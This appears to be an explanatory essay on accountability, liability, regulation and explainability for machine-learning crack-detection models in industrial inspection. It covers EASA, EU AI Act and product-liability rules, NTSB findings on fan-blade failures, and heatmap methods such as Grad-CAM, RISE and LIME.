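Suppose a model alerts the analyst at scores of 0.50 and above, and inspectors later find a crack in a part it had assessed. If the stored score is 0.46, investigators should ask who chose the threshold and on what evidence. If it is 0.02, the model scored the crack as sound metal, so they should look at the training data and the flaws used in qualification. If it is 0.93, the model flagged the crack and the analyst rejected the alert, perhaps because the previous 200 alerts had been false. The signed inspection form could be identical in all three cases, so investigators need the stored score to distinguish them. Aviation regulators have begun to ask for records of this kind.

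Stored data can also help find other faulty parts. Aviation Week's *Fan Blade Fatigue Evidence In United 777 Engine Failure* reports that Pratt & Whitney reviewed the records of all 9,600 or so blades it had overhauled, and that about 300 came out of service. But a second review only helps if it is more accurate than the first. In 2018, after a similar failure, reviewers had re-examined the images of the flight 328 blade and agreed with the original inspector. An improved model, by contrast, could quickly reanalyze every stored scan.

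After flight 328, the FAA required thermal imaging every 1,000 flights instead of every 6,500. It also required a new ultrasonic inspection, which now takes place every 275 flights. With these changes, the outcome depends less on any single reading.

### Four ways to divide the work

What a signature covers depends on how the analyst and the model share the analysis. ENIQ describes four such arrangements but states who is responsible in only two of them.

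| Arrangement | What the analyst examines | Who is responsible for a missed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The model independently checks the analyst's work | All the data | The analyst, by implication |
| The model alerts the analyst to suspicious areas | All the data, with areas marked | The analyst |
| The model screens out clean areas | Only the areas the model selects | The analyst for the selected areas, the model for the rest |
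| The model works alone | Nothing | Not stated |

ENIQ wants the model qualified even in the first arrangement, where a person still does the full analysis, because the model's result may sway that person. For example, an analyst who has correctly reported a crack might withdraw the report when the model classifies the area as sound. An unqualified model could then make the inspection worse than using no model.

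Alerts influence the analyst by design. The analyst remains responsible because they still go through all the data, but the marks also suggest where not to look closely. This arrangement can turn into screening without any change to the software, if analysts stop re-reading all the data once they trust the model, as they did at Ringhals. The analyst's signature would look the same after this change but would cover far less human work. Experiments can test whether people keep checking carefully once they trust a model.

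Screening needs the strongest evidence that the model can detect and locate flaws, since no person examines the areas it leaves out. If the model also classifies or measures flaws, ENIQ wants those functions qualified too, because they may influence the analyst. ENIQ also places in this category models that process the data before a person sees them, in ways that human reasoning could not manage. The analyst may then examine every image but cannot tell whether the processing has removed a crack. A model that works alone must be qualified for every part of the analysis: detection, positioning, characterisation and sizing.

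Requiring qualification in all four arrangements makes sense because a model error can change the final result in each of them. Assigning responsibility for the screened-out areas to the model is less convincing, because a model can't lose a licence, pay compensation or justify its decision to a court. ENIQ's wording accurately describes how the work is divided but leaves open who is accountable for it.

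Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and offshore structures, says in its guidance on machine learning in inspection that responsibility for the outcome stays with qualified people and organisations, working within established engineering and quality assurance frameworks. This principle rules out blaming the software, but an employer could still use it to put most of the responsibility on the person who signs off the result. The guidance is advisory and does not replace mandatory requirements.

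### When the person who signs has no real control

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and Elish argues that a person who absorbs the blame similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In two of her examples, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, much of the attention fell on the operators and pilots.

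The failure that led Pratt & Whitney to re-examine its images in 2018 is a good test of this objection. On 13 February that year, a fan blade broke on United Airlines flight 1175 over the Pacific. The aircraft landed safely. The NTSB's *Aviation Incident Final Report* (2021) describes an indication at the crack's origin in the blade's 2010 thermal image, and a larger one in 2015. Inspectors attributed both to the paint used in the test. In 2015 the inspector wrote "paint" in the record and sent the blade back into service.

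That inspector's written reason was wrong, but he had received only about 40 hours of training, all on the job and from the other inspector on the process. Certification for ultrasonic inspection required 40 hours in a classroom and 1,600 hours of practice. Pratt & Whitney had offered a course on thermal imaging but kept both inspectors out of it to clear a backlog of blades. When they rejected a blade, no engineer told them whether they had been right. The company did not have to provide a formal training programme because it still classed the method as "new and emerging" after 13 years and more than 9,000 blades. The NTSB named this classification as the cause of the failure and the lack of feedback as a contributing factor.

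So the investigators did not use the inspector as a crumple zone, and they had not done so after the Pensacola accident either. This is only limited evidence against the idea that blame always falls on the nearest person, because the NTSB does not assign fault or liability, and an employer, a prosecutor or a court may reach a different conclusion. The working conditions it found are also the ones Elish warns about, since the inspectors had to make the decision without the training or feedback they needed to make it well. Companies could repeat the mistake with machine learning if they treat it as an emerging technology for years.

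The objection does not apply equally to all inspectors who work with software. In the flight 328 case, the inspector reading the images had the two indications on the screen and a procedure that called for a second test or a review. That inspector could have prevented the miss, even without a formal training programme. At a plant that uses a model to screen its data, the model might select 3% for an analyst to read. An analyst who reads that part carefully can reasonably answer for it, but signing for the other 97% would mean vouching for data the analyst had no practical chance to check.

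Lloyd's Register's principle is therefore sound only if each party answers for what it controls. The analyst's sign-off should state which data the analyst examined. The developer can answer for how the model performs on the parts and under the conditions covered by testing, the qualification body for its assessment of the evidence, and the plant or workshop for using the approved version within those limits and giving its analysts enough time. The sign-off then does not imply that the analyst read all the data, and someone must still explain a miss in any part of it.

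### What an injured person can claim in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, covers compensation claims by people injured by defective products. It explicitly counts software as a product, whereas the old directive of 1985 did not mention software. The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (a May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December), and the old one still covers earlier products.

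A manufacturer is liable for its defective products even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. This could well apply to a model built to find cracks. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so an engine maker could not avoid the rules by building its own model.

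Suppose an engine disk breaks and injures a passenger soon after a model passed the disk, and the passenger sues the model's developer. Normally, a claimant must prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The Directive makes this easier in several ways.

1. The passenger presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court then orders the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the developer to present the material in an easily understandable form.
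3. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the model was defective.
4. If the developer does disclose it, the passenger may still face excessive difficulties because of technical or scientific complexity. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the passenger shows that what is to be presumed is likely.
5. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

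The fourth step matters most for an opaque model. The passenger does not have to explain why the network gave the crack a low score. It might be enough to show that the crack was well within the range the model was supposed to detect and that the scan was good, although courts have yet to decide such a case. The Directive does not require the developer to make the model interpretable, but it does give the developer a reason to keep good records and understand the model, because a company that can't explain a miss will find it harder to rebut a presumption.

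The Directive has important gaps. Only natural persons can claim, and damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes does not count, so an airline could not recover the cost of its engine. Nuclear accidents are excluded to the extent that international conventions cover them. A developer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, and developers of opaque models may well try this defence. Claims normally expire ten years after the product came onto the market. If a model went on sale in 2027 and missed a crack that caused an accident in 2038, the passenger would probably be too late to claim, unless the developer had substantially modified the model in the meantime.

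The Directive also barely addresses the inspector or the workshop. It makes manufacturers and others in the supply chain, such as importers, liable, but not a workshop that merely uses someone else's model. An injured person would have to sue the workshop under national law, without these presumptions, and would usually have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but later withdrew them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing such rules back.

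An EU directive generally binds private companies only once a member state has turned it into national law, and many states are late. About four months before the deadline, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states, including Germany, Italy and Sweden, had drafts. Seven had taken first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain. On 1 December, Nicolas told German readers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) to expect the new rules from the 9th. Januschewsky reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December.

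The national laws may also differ on the threshold for the presumptions, which matters most for opaque models. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", so claimants there might obtain the presumptions more easily. The Directive does not expressly allow states to vary this threshold, and courts may have to decide whether states can.

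## What do regulators require a model to explain?

Liability law deals with a missed crack after it has hurt someone, but regulators can set conditions before a workshop or plant uses a model. They could require an explanation of the model's reasoning, so that the inspector knows why it classified a particular weld as sound, or of its limits, so that the inspector knows which welds the developer tested it on, how often it missed a crack, and under what conditions its results are unreliable. Regulators mostly ask for information about limits. Europe's aviation regulator asks for both, but its detailed requirements are still guidance and drafts.

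### What EASA asks of developers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and prepares the EU's aviation safety rules. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which lists objectives for companies seeking approval for a model.

EASA separates explanations by audience. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need detailed insight into the design. Operational explainability is for end users, such as a maintenance engineer reading an indication on a screen, who need to understand a result well enough to act on it.

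For the technical audience, the company first lists who needs an explanation and why. At a minimum, the explanations should clarify how outputs depend on inputs, help find bias left over from training, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. For example, they should reveal whether a network is responding to a lead letter in the corner of a radiograph. Objectives EXP-03 to EXP-09 then set out what the company should provide. The inspection examples in the last column do not come from EASA.

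| Objective | What the company should provide | Example for a crack-finding model |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-03 | Documented methods for explaining the model as a whole, a single output, or both | A heatmap for one scan |
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output | A score with a measured error rate |
| EXP-05 | A check that inputs stay within the operating domain | A warning that a panel is thicker than any in the tests |
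| EXP-06 | A check that outputs stay within the specified performance limits | A warning that the reported crack is longer than the part |
| EXP-07 | A check that confidence stays at the specified level | Referral of a doubtful indication to a second analyst |
| EXP-08 | Storage of the results of these three checks | A log of every warning |
| EXP-09 | A record of the operational data needed to explain the model's behaviour later, and a way to retrieve it | The scan, the score and the analyst's response |

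The input check in EXP-05 covers distribution as well as range. Suppose the developer tested the model on panels from 2 to 10 mm thick, most of them under 4 mm, and a workshop starts receiving mainly 9 mm panels. Every panel is within the tested range, but there is little evidence of how the model performs at that thickness.

Only EXP-03 concerns how the model arrives at its outputs, and the company chooses the method of explanation. EASA's examples for convolutional networks include pictures of the patterns that kernels respond to and heatmaps for single outputs. EASA calls these illustrative and expects research to produce better practices. EXP-04 to EXP-08 are useful even though a company could meet them with a model that nobody understands, because an inspector who learns that a panel is outside the tested range has a good reason to distrust the result without knowing anything about the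 network's weights.

EASA also puts testing before explanation. It uses "learning assurance" to mean the planned steps a developer takes to show that the data, the training and the resulting performance are adequate. EASA considers explainability "impractical" without the confidence that these steps provide, but it concedes that learning assurance may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough.

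The recording objective serves three groups. The organisation using the model monitors whether its use is safe. The developer looks for changes in the incoming data that could make the model less accurate. After an accident, official investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and look for moments when cooperation between the user and the model broke down. This may require images of what the user did at the workstation.

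EASA evidently had aircraft in mind when it suggested ways to meet EXP-09, since it asks for crash-resistant memory if the system flies but does not suggest a retention period. A workshop may need to keep its inspection data for years. The blade that broke on United flight 328 in February 2021 had its last thermal inspection in 2016, so the images had to survive for more than four years to be of any use. A sensible minimum retention period for inspection data would be the remaining life of the part.

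### What EASA asks for the inspector

In EASA's scheme, how much explanation an end user needs depends on how people and the system share authority. At Level 1A the system only supplies information, and EASA sees no need for explanations beyond existing practice. At Level 1B it supports a decision, so the user needs enough explanation to make that decision. Level 2 systems take decisions or actions themselves under human oversight, and at Level 3A a person steps in only when necessary. Level 3B, the most autonomous, has no end user, so an inspection model at that level would not have to provide operational explanations to an inspector, although developers and investigators would still need explanations.

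From Level 1B upwards, EASA wants explanations to be clear, relevant to the task, suitably detailed, well timed and valid. It considers an explanation relevant if the user can use it to judge whether the system's output is appropriate. EASA says an explanation could include the logic behind a result or the weight given to each factor, which would describe the model's reasoning. It could also include the assumptions and context of the training, which help the user recognise the model's limits.

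EASA acknowledges that more detail is not always better. If an inspector spends 30 seconds on each explanation, 200 alerts add 100 minutes of work. EASA suggests letting users adjust the level of detail and ask for more when they need it. Training can also provide some of the explanation beforehand, so that inspectors know how the system tends to behave.

EASA covers validity in a single sentence. Under Objective EXP-17, the company should ensure that the explanation is valid for each output relevant to the task. EASA gives advice on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but suggests no way to ensure validity. Those other qualities are of little use if the explanation is invalid. For example, a heatmap could highlight a crack clearly and promptly when the network had actually responded to the edge of the image.

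### EASA's example of damage in heat images

One use case in the Concept Paper is close to the work described so far. An inspector takes an infrared image of a heated composite aircraft part. Water in the honeycomb core, or a layer that has come loose, changes how the material stores and conducts heat, so the damaged spot stands out. EASA describes a portable device that marks suspicious areas on the image and reports the type and severity of the damage. It could also display earlier repairs and the largest damage allowed at that location, which inspectors now have to look up in handbooks.

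EASA places the device at Level 1B, which it calls human assistance. The device helps the inspector decide whether the structure is free of defects, has only allowable damage, or needs a closer inspection or repair before the aircraft flies again. The inspector makes the final decision and signs off the inspection. EASA considers higher levels technically possible later, but they would require new rules and a change in how the industry thinks about maintenance.

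The classification assumes that the inspector looks at the whole image. If the device showed only the images in which it had found something, no person would evaluate the rest. A screening model like the one at Ringhals would be hard to describe as assistance, even if a person signed the final report.

EASA compares training the model with calibrating equipment. An EU maintenance rule, M.A.608, already requires workshops to calibrate their tools to an officially recognised standard. In NDT, the aircraft manufacturer specifies the artificial defects used for calibration. Under EASA's approach to machine learning, the manufacturer likewise defines the data set on which the workshop trains the model. The workshop then demonstrates that the model classifies all the standard samples correctly. Each version of the model may be used only on the type of structure it was trained for, just as an inspector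 may be qualified for only some methods and structures.

This comparison fits machine learning into a system that workshops and authorities already understand, and it gives the manufacturer control over the reference data. It is a weak technical argument because, unlike training, calibration changes only a few settings, and physics can predict how those changes affect the detection of other defects. A network that has overfitted, in effect memorising the data set, could classify every sample correctly and still miss the damage in the next image. The demonstration is informative only if the manufacturer holds back some samples from training.

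Two workshops that calibrate the same type of instrument on the same block will have nearly identical instruments, but training the same network on the same images may give them noticeably different models, because training usually starts from random weights. Evidence from one workshop would then not automatically apply to the other. A supplier can avoid this by training the model once and delivering the same frozen version to everyone.

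EASA names complacency and over-reliance as the main safety risk. An inspector who is very confident in the device may check less thoroughly when it classifies a detail as harmless, which could lead to a catastrophic failure. EASA holds that, as long as a person makes the final decision, this risk can be treated like the other human factors that safety management systems already address. That seems optimistic. Workshops know how to plan around night shifts and interruptions, but the temptation to trust a device that is almost always right is a different kind of problem.

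In this use case, EASA does not work out what explanation the device should show the inspector or how a company would demonstrate that the explanation was valid.

### What is binding in European aviation

The maintenance rule, which is binding today, lets a workshop replace the equipment specified by the manufacturer with a verified equivalent. EASA reads this as implicitly allowing machine learning. The workshop has to demonstrate to the authority that the replacement has equivalent detection capability, but it does not have to explain how the model reaches its results.

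The Concept Paper is guidance, and EASA describes it as not yet definitive or detailed. But EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects, so a company seeking approval would be unwise to ignore it.

On 10 November 2025, EASA took the first step towards formal rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications remain a proposal, and a list of recent work that EASA presented in September 2026 contains no second proposal.

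EASA (2026) released a draft update of the guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 systems and further techniques, such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules).

In a discussion paper at a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) addressed tools used by approved organisations, which would include maintenance workshops. Under the approach it described, a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs in safety-related work without such verification, qualification should match the risk. Because this is a discussion paper, companies cannot rely on it as an exemption.

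Whether a model qualifies for the exemption depends largely on what "fully" and "independently" mean. Suppose a model divides a scan into 1,000 areas and flags 30. An analyst who examines only those 30 has verified 3% of the outputs, because the model has also classified the other 970 areas as sound. Any crack it missed would be among those 970. An analyst who examines all 1,000 areas with the model's marks on the screen has verified every output, but hardly independently. The case for an exemption is clearest when the analyst completes the analysis before seeing the model's results. Even then, ENIQ, the European nuclear network, wants qualification, because the model may still sway the analyst.

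### When the EU AI Act applies to inspection software

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. Among the systems it permits, those it classifies as high-risk face the strictest requirements. Inspection software can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product must need an assessment by an independent body. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and its point 2 covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, among other infrastructure.

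The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, changed the definition of a safety component. The term now means a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI used only for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety, such as a camera that checks the colour of a cover, does not qualify. A model that looks for cracks in a pressure vessel is not excluded merely because its supplier calls it quality control, since the exclusion does not apply to systems whose failure would endanger health and safety.

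The amended definition doesn't settle whether inspection software counts as a "safety component". Software that inspects a turbine disk in a workshop never becomes part of the disk or the engine, so a company could argue that it is a tool and not a safety component of any product. But its failure plainly endangers people, which was the reason for having the category.

| Software | Likely position under the Act | Date |
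|---|---|---|
| Crack detection in aircraft engine parts | Aviation rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account | When those rules are adopted |
| Safety functions of a robotic inspection cell | Machinery rules, with equivalent requirements to be added | By 2 August 2028 |
| Crack detection in pressure vessels | High-risk through Annex I, if it counts as a safety component | 2 August 2028 |
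| Crack detection in gas pipelines or power plants | High-risk through Annex III, if it counts as a safety component | 2 December 2027 |
| Checks of appearance only | Not a safety component | None |

In aviation, the Act mainly works through other legislation. When the European Commission adopts rules under the civil aviation regulation, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, which leaves it more freedom than if those requirements applied directly. The Omnibus extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* sets out, and moved machinery to a similar arrangement.

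Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system may also fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm and, for example, only improves the result of a completed human activity. The supplier of a model that re-checks an analyst's finished work on a gas pipeline might try to use this exception, but ENIQ's concern about models that sway the analyst would count against the claim.

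### Later dates and missing standards

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The amending regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

Lawmakers gave the lack of technical standards as a main reason for delaying the requirements. A company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements, which is much easier than working out for itself what phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" mean. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October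 2026, and the rest were still in development. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have made the start of the requirements depend on whether standards or other support were available. The final law sets fixed dates, so the requirements will apply even if the standards are late again.

The Omnibus left the wording of the duties on records, transparency and oversight unchanged, but its new definition of a safety component and its separate treatment of machinery affect which inspection systems the Act covers. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gained time. This is fair for the duties, but the changes to coverage are more than cosmetic.

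Older models get a further advantage. A supplier that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An unchanged crack detector first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2035 without the records or transparency required of a new competitor. If retraining counts as a significant change, a supplier that retrains a model to correct a weakness would lose this advantage.

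### Records, transparency and human oversight

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help to identify risks, monitor the system after its sale, and check how it operates in use. Other articles require suppliers and users to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. For inspection, a suitable period has to be much longer than six months, because a crack may take years to break a part. A pipeline operator that deleted its logs after six months would probably have none left when investigators asked for them.

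*Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough that the organisation using it can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Suppliers must provide instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable".

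It is unclear how much this requires of an opaque model. On a strict reading, nobody can interpret a crack score without knowing what produced it, so the supplier would have to add some form of explanation. On a lenient reading, an analyst can interpret a score of 0.93 if the instructions state how often such a score corresponds to a real crack. The phrase "where applicable" supports the lenient reading, since it implies that some systems will have no explanation function to describe. The missing standards or a court could settle the question.

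*Article 14* requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much. They must also be able to interpret the output, override it, and stop the system. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides and using patterns of disagreement to improve the model and staff training. In an inspection, such a record might show that analysts reject almost every alert from one type of weld, which could mean either that the model is poor or that the analysts have stopped examining the alerts.

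An analyst's power to override the model helps with false calls but much less with misses, which are in areas the model did not flag. Misses are the more dangerous error, and analysts with every power that Article 14 requires could still be unable to correct them unless they regularly read some of the unflagged data.

These three articles mostly concern a system's behaviour and limits. Article 86, on the right to explanation, is the closest the Act comes to guaranteeing reasons for an individual result. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can obtain an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right is meant for cases such as a refused loan or job application. It covers Annex III systems except those in point 2, which includes energy supply and other infrastructure,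 and it does not cover product-safety systems under Annex I. The family of someone killed by a burst pipeline could not use it to learn why a model had passed the weld, and would have to rely on disclosure in a liability case.

### The American regulators

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, distinguishes learned AI, which is frozen, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use and so needs assurance that continues during operation. The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because this obscures the responsibility of the people who design and use it. ENIQ's remark that responsibility can pass to the model is an example of such language.

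The roadmap is a plan and creates no obligations for workshops. The binding maintenance rule is similar to the European one. If the manufacturer recommends particular test equipment, the workshop must use that equipment or an equivalent acceptable to the FAA. Both rules concern how well the equipment performs and do not require an account of the model's reasoning.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies even more heavily on practical trials. Its regulations make parts of an engineering code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers mandatory. Appendix VIII of Section XI of that code requires ultrasonic procedures, equipment and personnel to be qualified on test pieces with known flaws, whose locations are hidden from the candidates. Nobody has to explain how an analyst recognises a crack, provided the analyst finds enough of the flaws and makes few enough false calls. The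 NRC's AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 prepares its staff to assess AI applications, but does not separately require models to be explained.

ENIQ asks for a technical justification as well as such a trial. A plant can supply the justification for a model without being able to say why the model gave a particular score.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience with image-reading models than any of these regulators. In 2024, it and the Canadian and British authorities published principles on the transparency of machine-learning medical devices. The principles define transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic. The regulators attach that qualification to logic but not to performance or limitations, so they regard an account of a device's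 reasoning as useful but accept that some devices will not have one.

The principles are not binding, and neither is the FDA's more detailed draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, which recommends telling users about a model's data, performance and known limitations. Companies must obtain the FDA's authorisation before selling a device that needs it, and for image-reading software the evidence consists largely of accuracy tests.

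US law gives legal weight to software's explanation of its reasoning in one situation. Some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. EASA's September statement also relies on a check by the user, but of the output rather than the reasons. Congress excluded software that analyses medical images, the kind most similar to an NDT model, from the US exemption, however good its explanations might be.

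### A sector without a rule book

Companies that inspect wind-turbine blades photograph them with drones and use AI to find cracks, erosion and lightning damage. Standards exist for the design and structural testing of blades, but not yet for this use of AI (*Blade Inspection Runs on AI but No Rule Book Exists Yet*, Windtech International). No specific rule requires these companies to explain the model's reasoning or describe its limits.

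Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships and offshore structures, has published *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), which offers recommendations for assessing these systems and examples of risk assessments but is not specific to blades. The AI Act might also apply if a blade-inspection model counts as a safety component in the supply of electricity, but this is as uncertain as it is for other inspection tools.

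Without common rules, the owner of a wind farm has to specify in the contract what the inspection company must disclose, and even an accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose 100 blades have five defects each, and a model finds four of the five on every blade. One company could report that it identified 100% of the damaged blades, while another using the same model could report that it found 80% of the defects. Neither figure would show whether the model always misses the same type of crack. The owner would need to know which defects the model was tested on, how large they were, how the company counted them and what it does with images in which the model finds no defects. A rule requiring this information would help owners more than a general demand for explainable AI.

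## Do heatmaps show what a model based its decision on?

Developers who have to explain an image-reading model often show a heatmap. EASA requires an explanation to be valid, which for a heatmap can mean either that the bright area lies on the defect (location) or that it marks the pixels that drove the model's output (faithfulness).

For the network that classified welds by a lead letter in the corner of the radiograph, a heatmap that highlights the letter is faithful, although the letter is nowhere near the crack. A heatmap that highlights the crack has the right location but is unfaithful, and it is more dangerous because an inspector would see nothing wrong with it. Anyone who knows where the defect is can check location by eye, but checking faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

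### Grad-CAM: heatmaps from gradients

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that works with a wide range of convolutional networks. The method uses the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps respond to complicated patterns but still show roughly where each pattern is in the image.

1. The network processes the image as usual. The program stores the layer's feature maps $A^k$ and the raw score $y$ for the class of interest, such as "crack".
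2. Back-propagation calculates how much the score would change if each value in each feature map rose slightly.
3. The program averages these gradients over all $Z$ positions $p$ in a feature map, which gives the map a single weight $w_k$:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{p} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k(p)}$$

4. It adds up the feature maps using these weights and sets negative results to zero:

$$H = \max\left(0, \; \sum_k w_k A^k\right)$$

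5. It enlarges the result to the size of the image and colours it.

Suppose the layer has only two feature maps with four values each, and their average gradients are 0.5 and −0.2. Then

$$0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - 0.2 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.0 & 0.1 \\ 0 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 2.0 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

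and the top left quarter of the image lights up. The bottom right quarter counted against the class, so it stays dark.

Grad-CAM takes little compute, since it runs the network forwards once and backwards only part of the way, but its maps are coarse. In VGG, a widely used network, the last feature maps measure 14 by 14, so on an image 224 pixels wide each value covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The heatmap marks the whole block even if the crack in it is only three pixels wide. Enlarging the map to the size of the image then smooths the blocks into a blurred patch, which hides how coarse the map is.

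The averaging in step 3 also discards information. If a feature map's gradient is +1 at half the positions and −1 at the other half, its weight is zero and it disappears from the heatmap, even though it affects the score. The formula doesn't guarantee faithfulness, so Selvaraju and colleagues tested for it. They covered patches of 2,510 photographs, recorded how much the score changed, and compared the results with their heatmaps. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean the same order of importance. This agreement is weak, though better than that of the earlier methods they compared.

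### RISE: heatmaps from masking

Covering parts of the image and watching the score is a more direct approach, and Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned it into a heatmap method of its own. For each mask, the program tosses a coin for every cell of a 7-by-7 grid and hides the cells that come up tails. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, shifts it by a random amount, blacks out the hidden parts and runs the network. After $N$ masks, the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is

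$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{f_1 M_1(\lambda) + f_2 M_2(\lambda) + \dots + f_N M_N(\lambda)}{N \bar{m}}$$

where $f_1$ is the network's score for the image under the first mask, $M_1(\lambda)$ is 1 if that mask leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it (or a value in between at a soft edge), and $\bar{m}$ is the share of pixels that an average mask leaves visible. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, apart from the soft edges this is simply the average score over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

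Suppose a network outputs 0.9 whenever one spot is visible and 0.1 whenever it is hidden. The spot then gets an importance of 0.9. Every distant pixel gets 0.5, because the spot is visible in about half of the masks that show that pixel. Since even an irrelevant pixel has a value well above zero, importance has to be judged by comparing pixels.

RISE needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so a plant could use it, unlike Grad-CAM, on a purchased model whose supplier keeps the weights secret. But each mask requires a full run of the model, and Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. At 10 milliseconds per run, 4,000 masks take 40 seconds. The maps are still fairly coarse, because a grid cell is 32 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, and random sampling can leave noise in the background.

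### LIME and SHAP: heatmaps from a simple local model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed approximating the network near a single image with a model simple enough to read. Their method, LIME, first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It greys out random sets of superpixels and records the network's score $f(z)$ for each altered image $z$. Then it fits a linear model $g$, which gives each superpixel one weight, by minimising

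$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \left( f(z) - g(z') \right)^2$$

Here $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which superpixels are visible, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more influence to altered images closer to the original $x$. The heatmap colours each superpixel by its weight in $g$.

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives LIME's default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images, so LIME usually needs less computation than RISE. In 2016, a LIME explanation for a large image network took about 10 minutes. LIME gives each superpixel a single weight, so it cannot distinguish a crack from the edge of the weld if both fall in the same one.

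LIME's explanation therefore depends heavily on how the image is divided into superpixels. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise can greatly change the superpixels, and with them the areas that LIME marks as relevant. This is a serious weakness for ultrasonic images, in which the metal's grain produces noise everywhere. *LIMEcraft* lets users draw the regions by hand. An inspector could then outline the weld root and see how much it contributed, but would learn nothing about regions nobody outlined. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines a similar difficulty with scanned documents by comparing ways of segmenting the page.

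A linear model also can't represent a network that responds to a combination of features. Suppose a network scores an ultrasonic image at 0.1 with neither the echo from a crack's tip nor the echo from its base, 0.3 with only the tip echo, 0.2 with only the base echo, and 0.9 with both. The tip echo adds 0.2 to the score when the base echo is absent and 0.7 when it is present, so no single weight can describe its effect.

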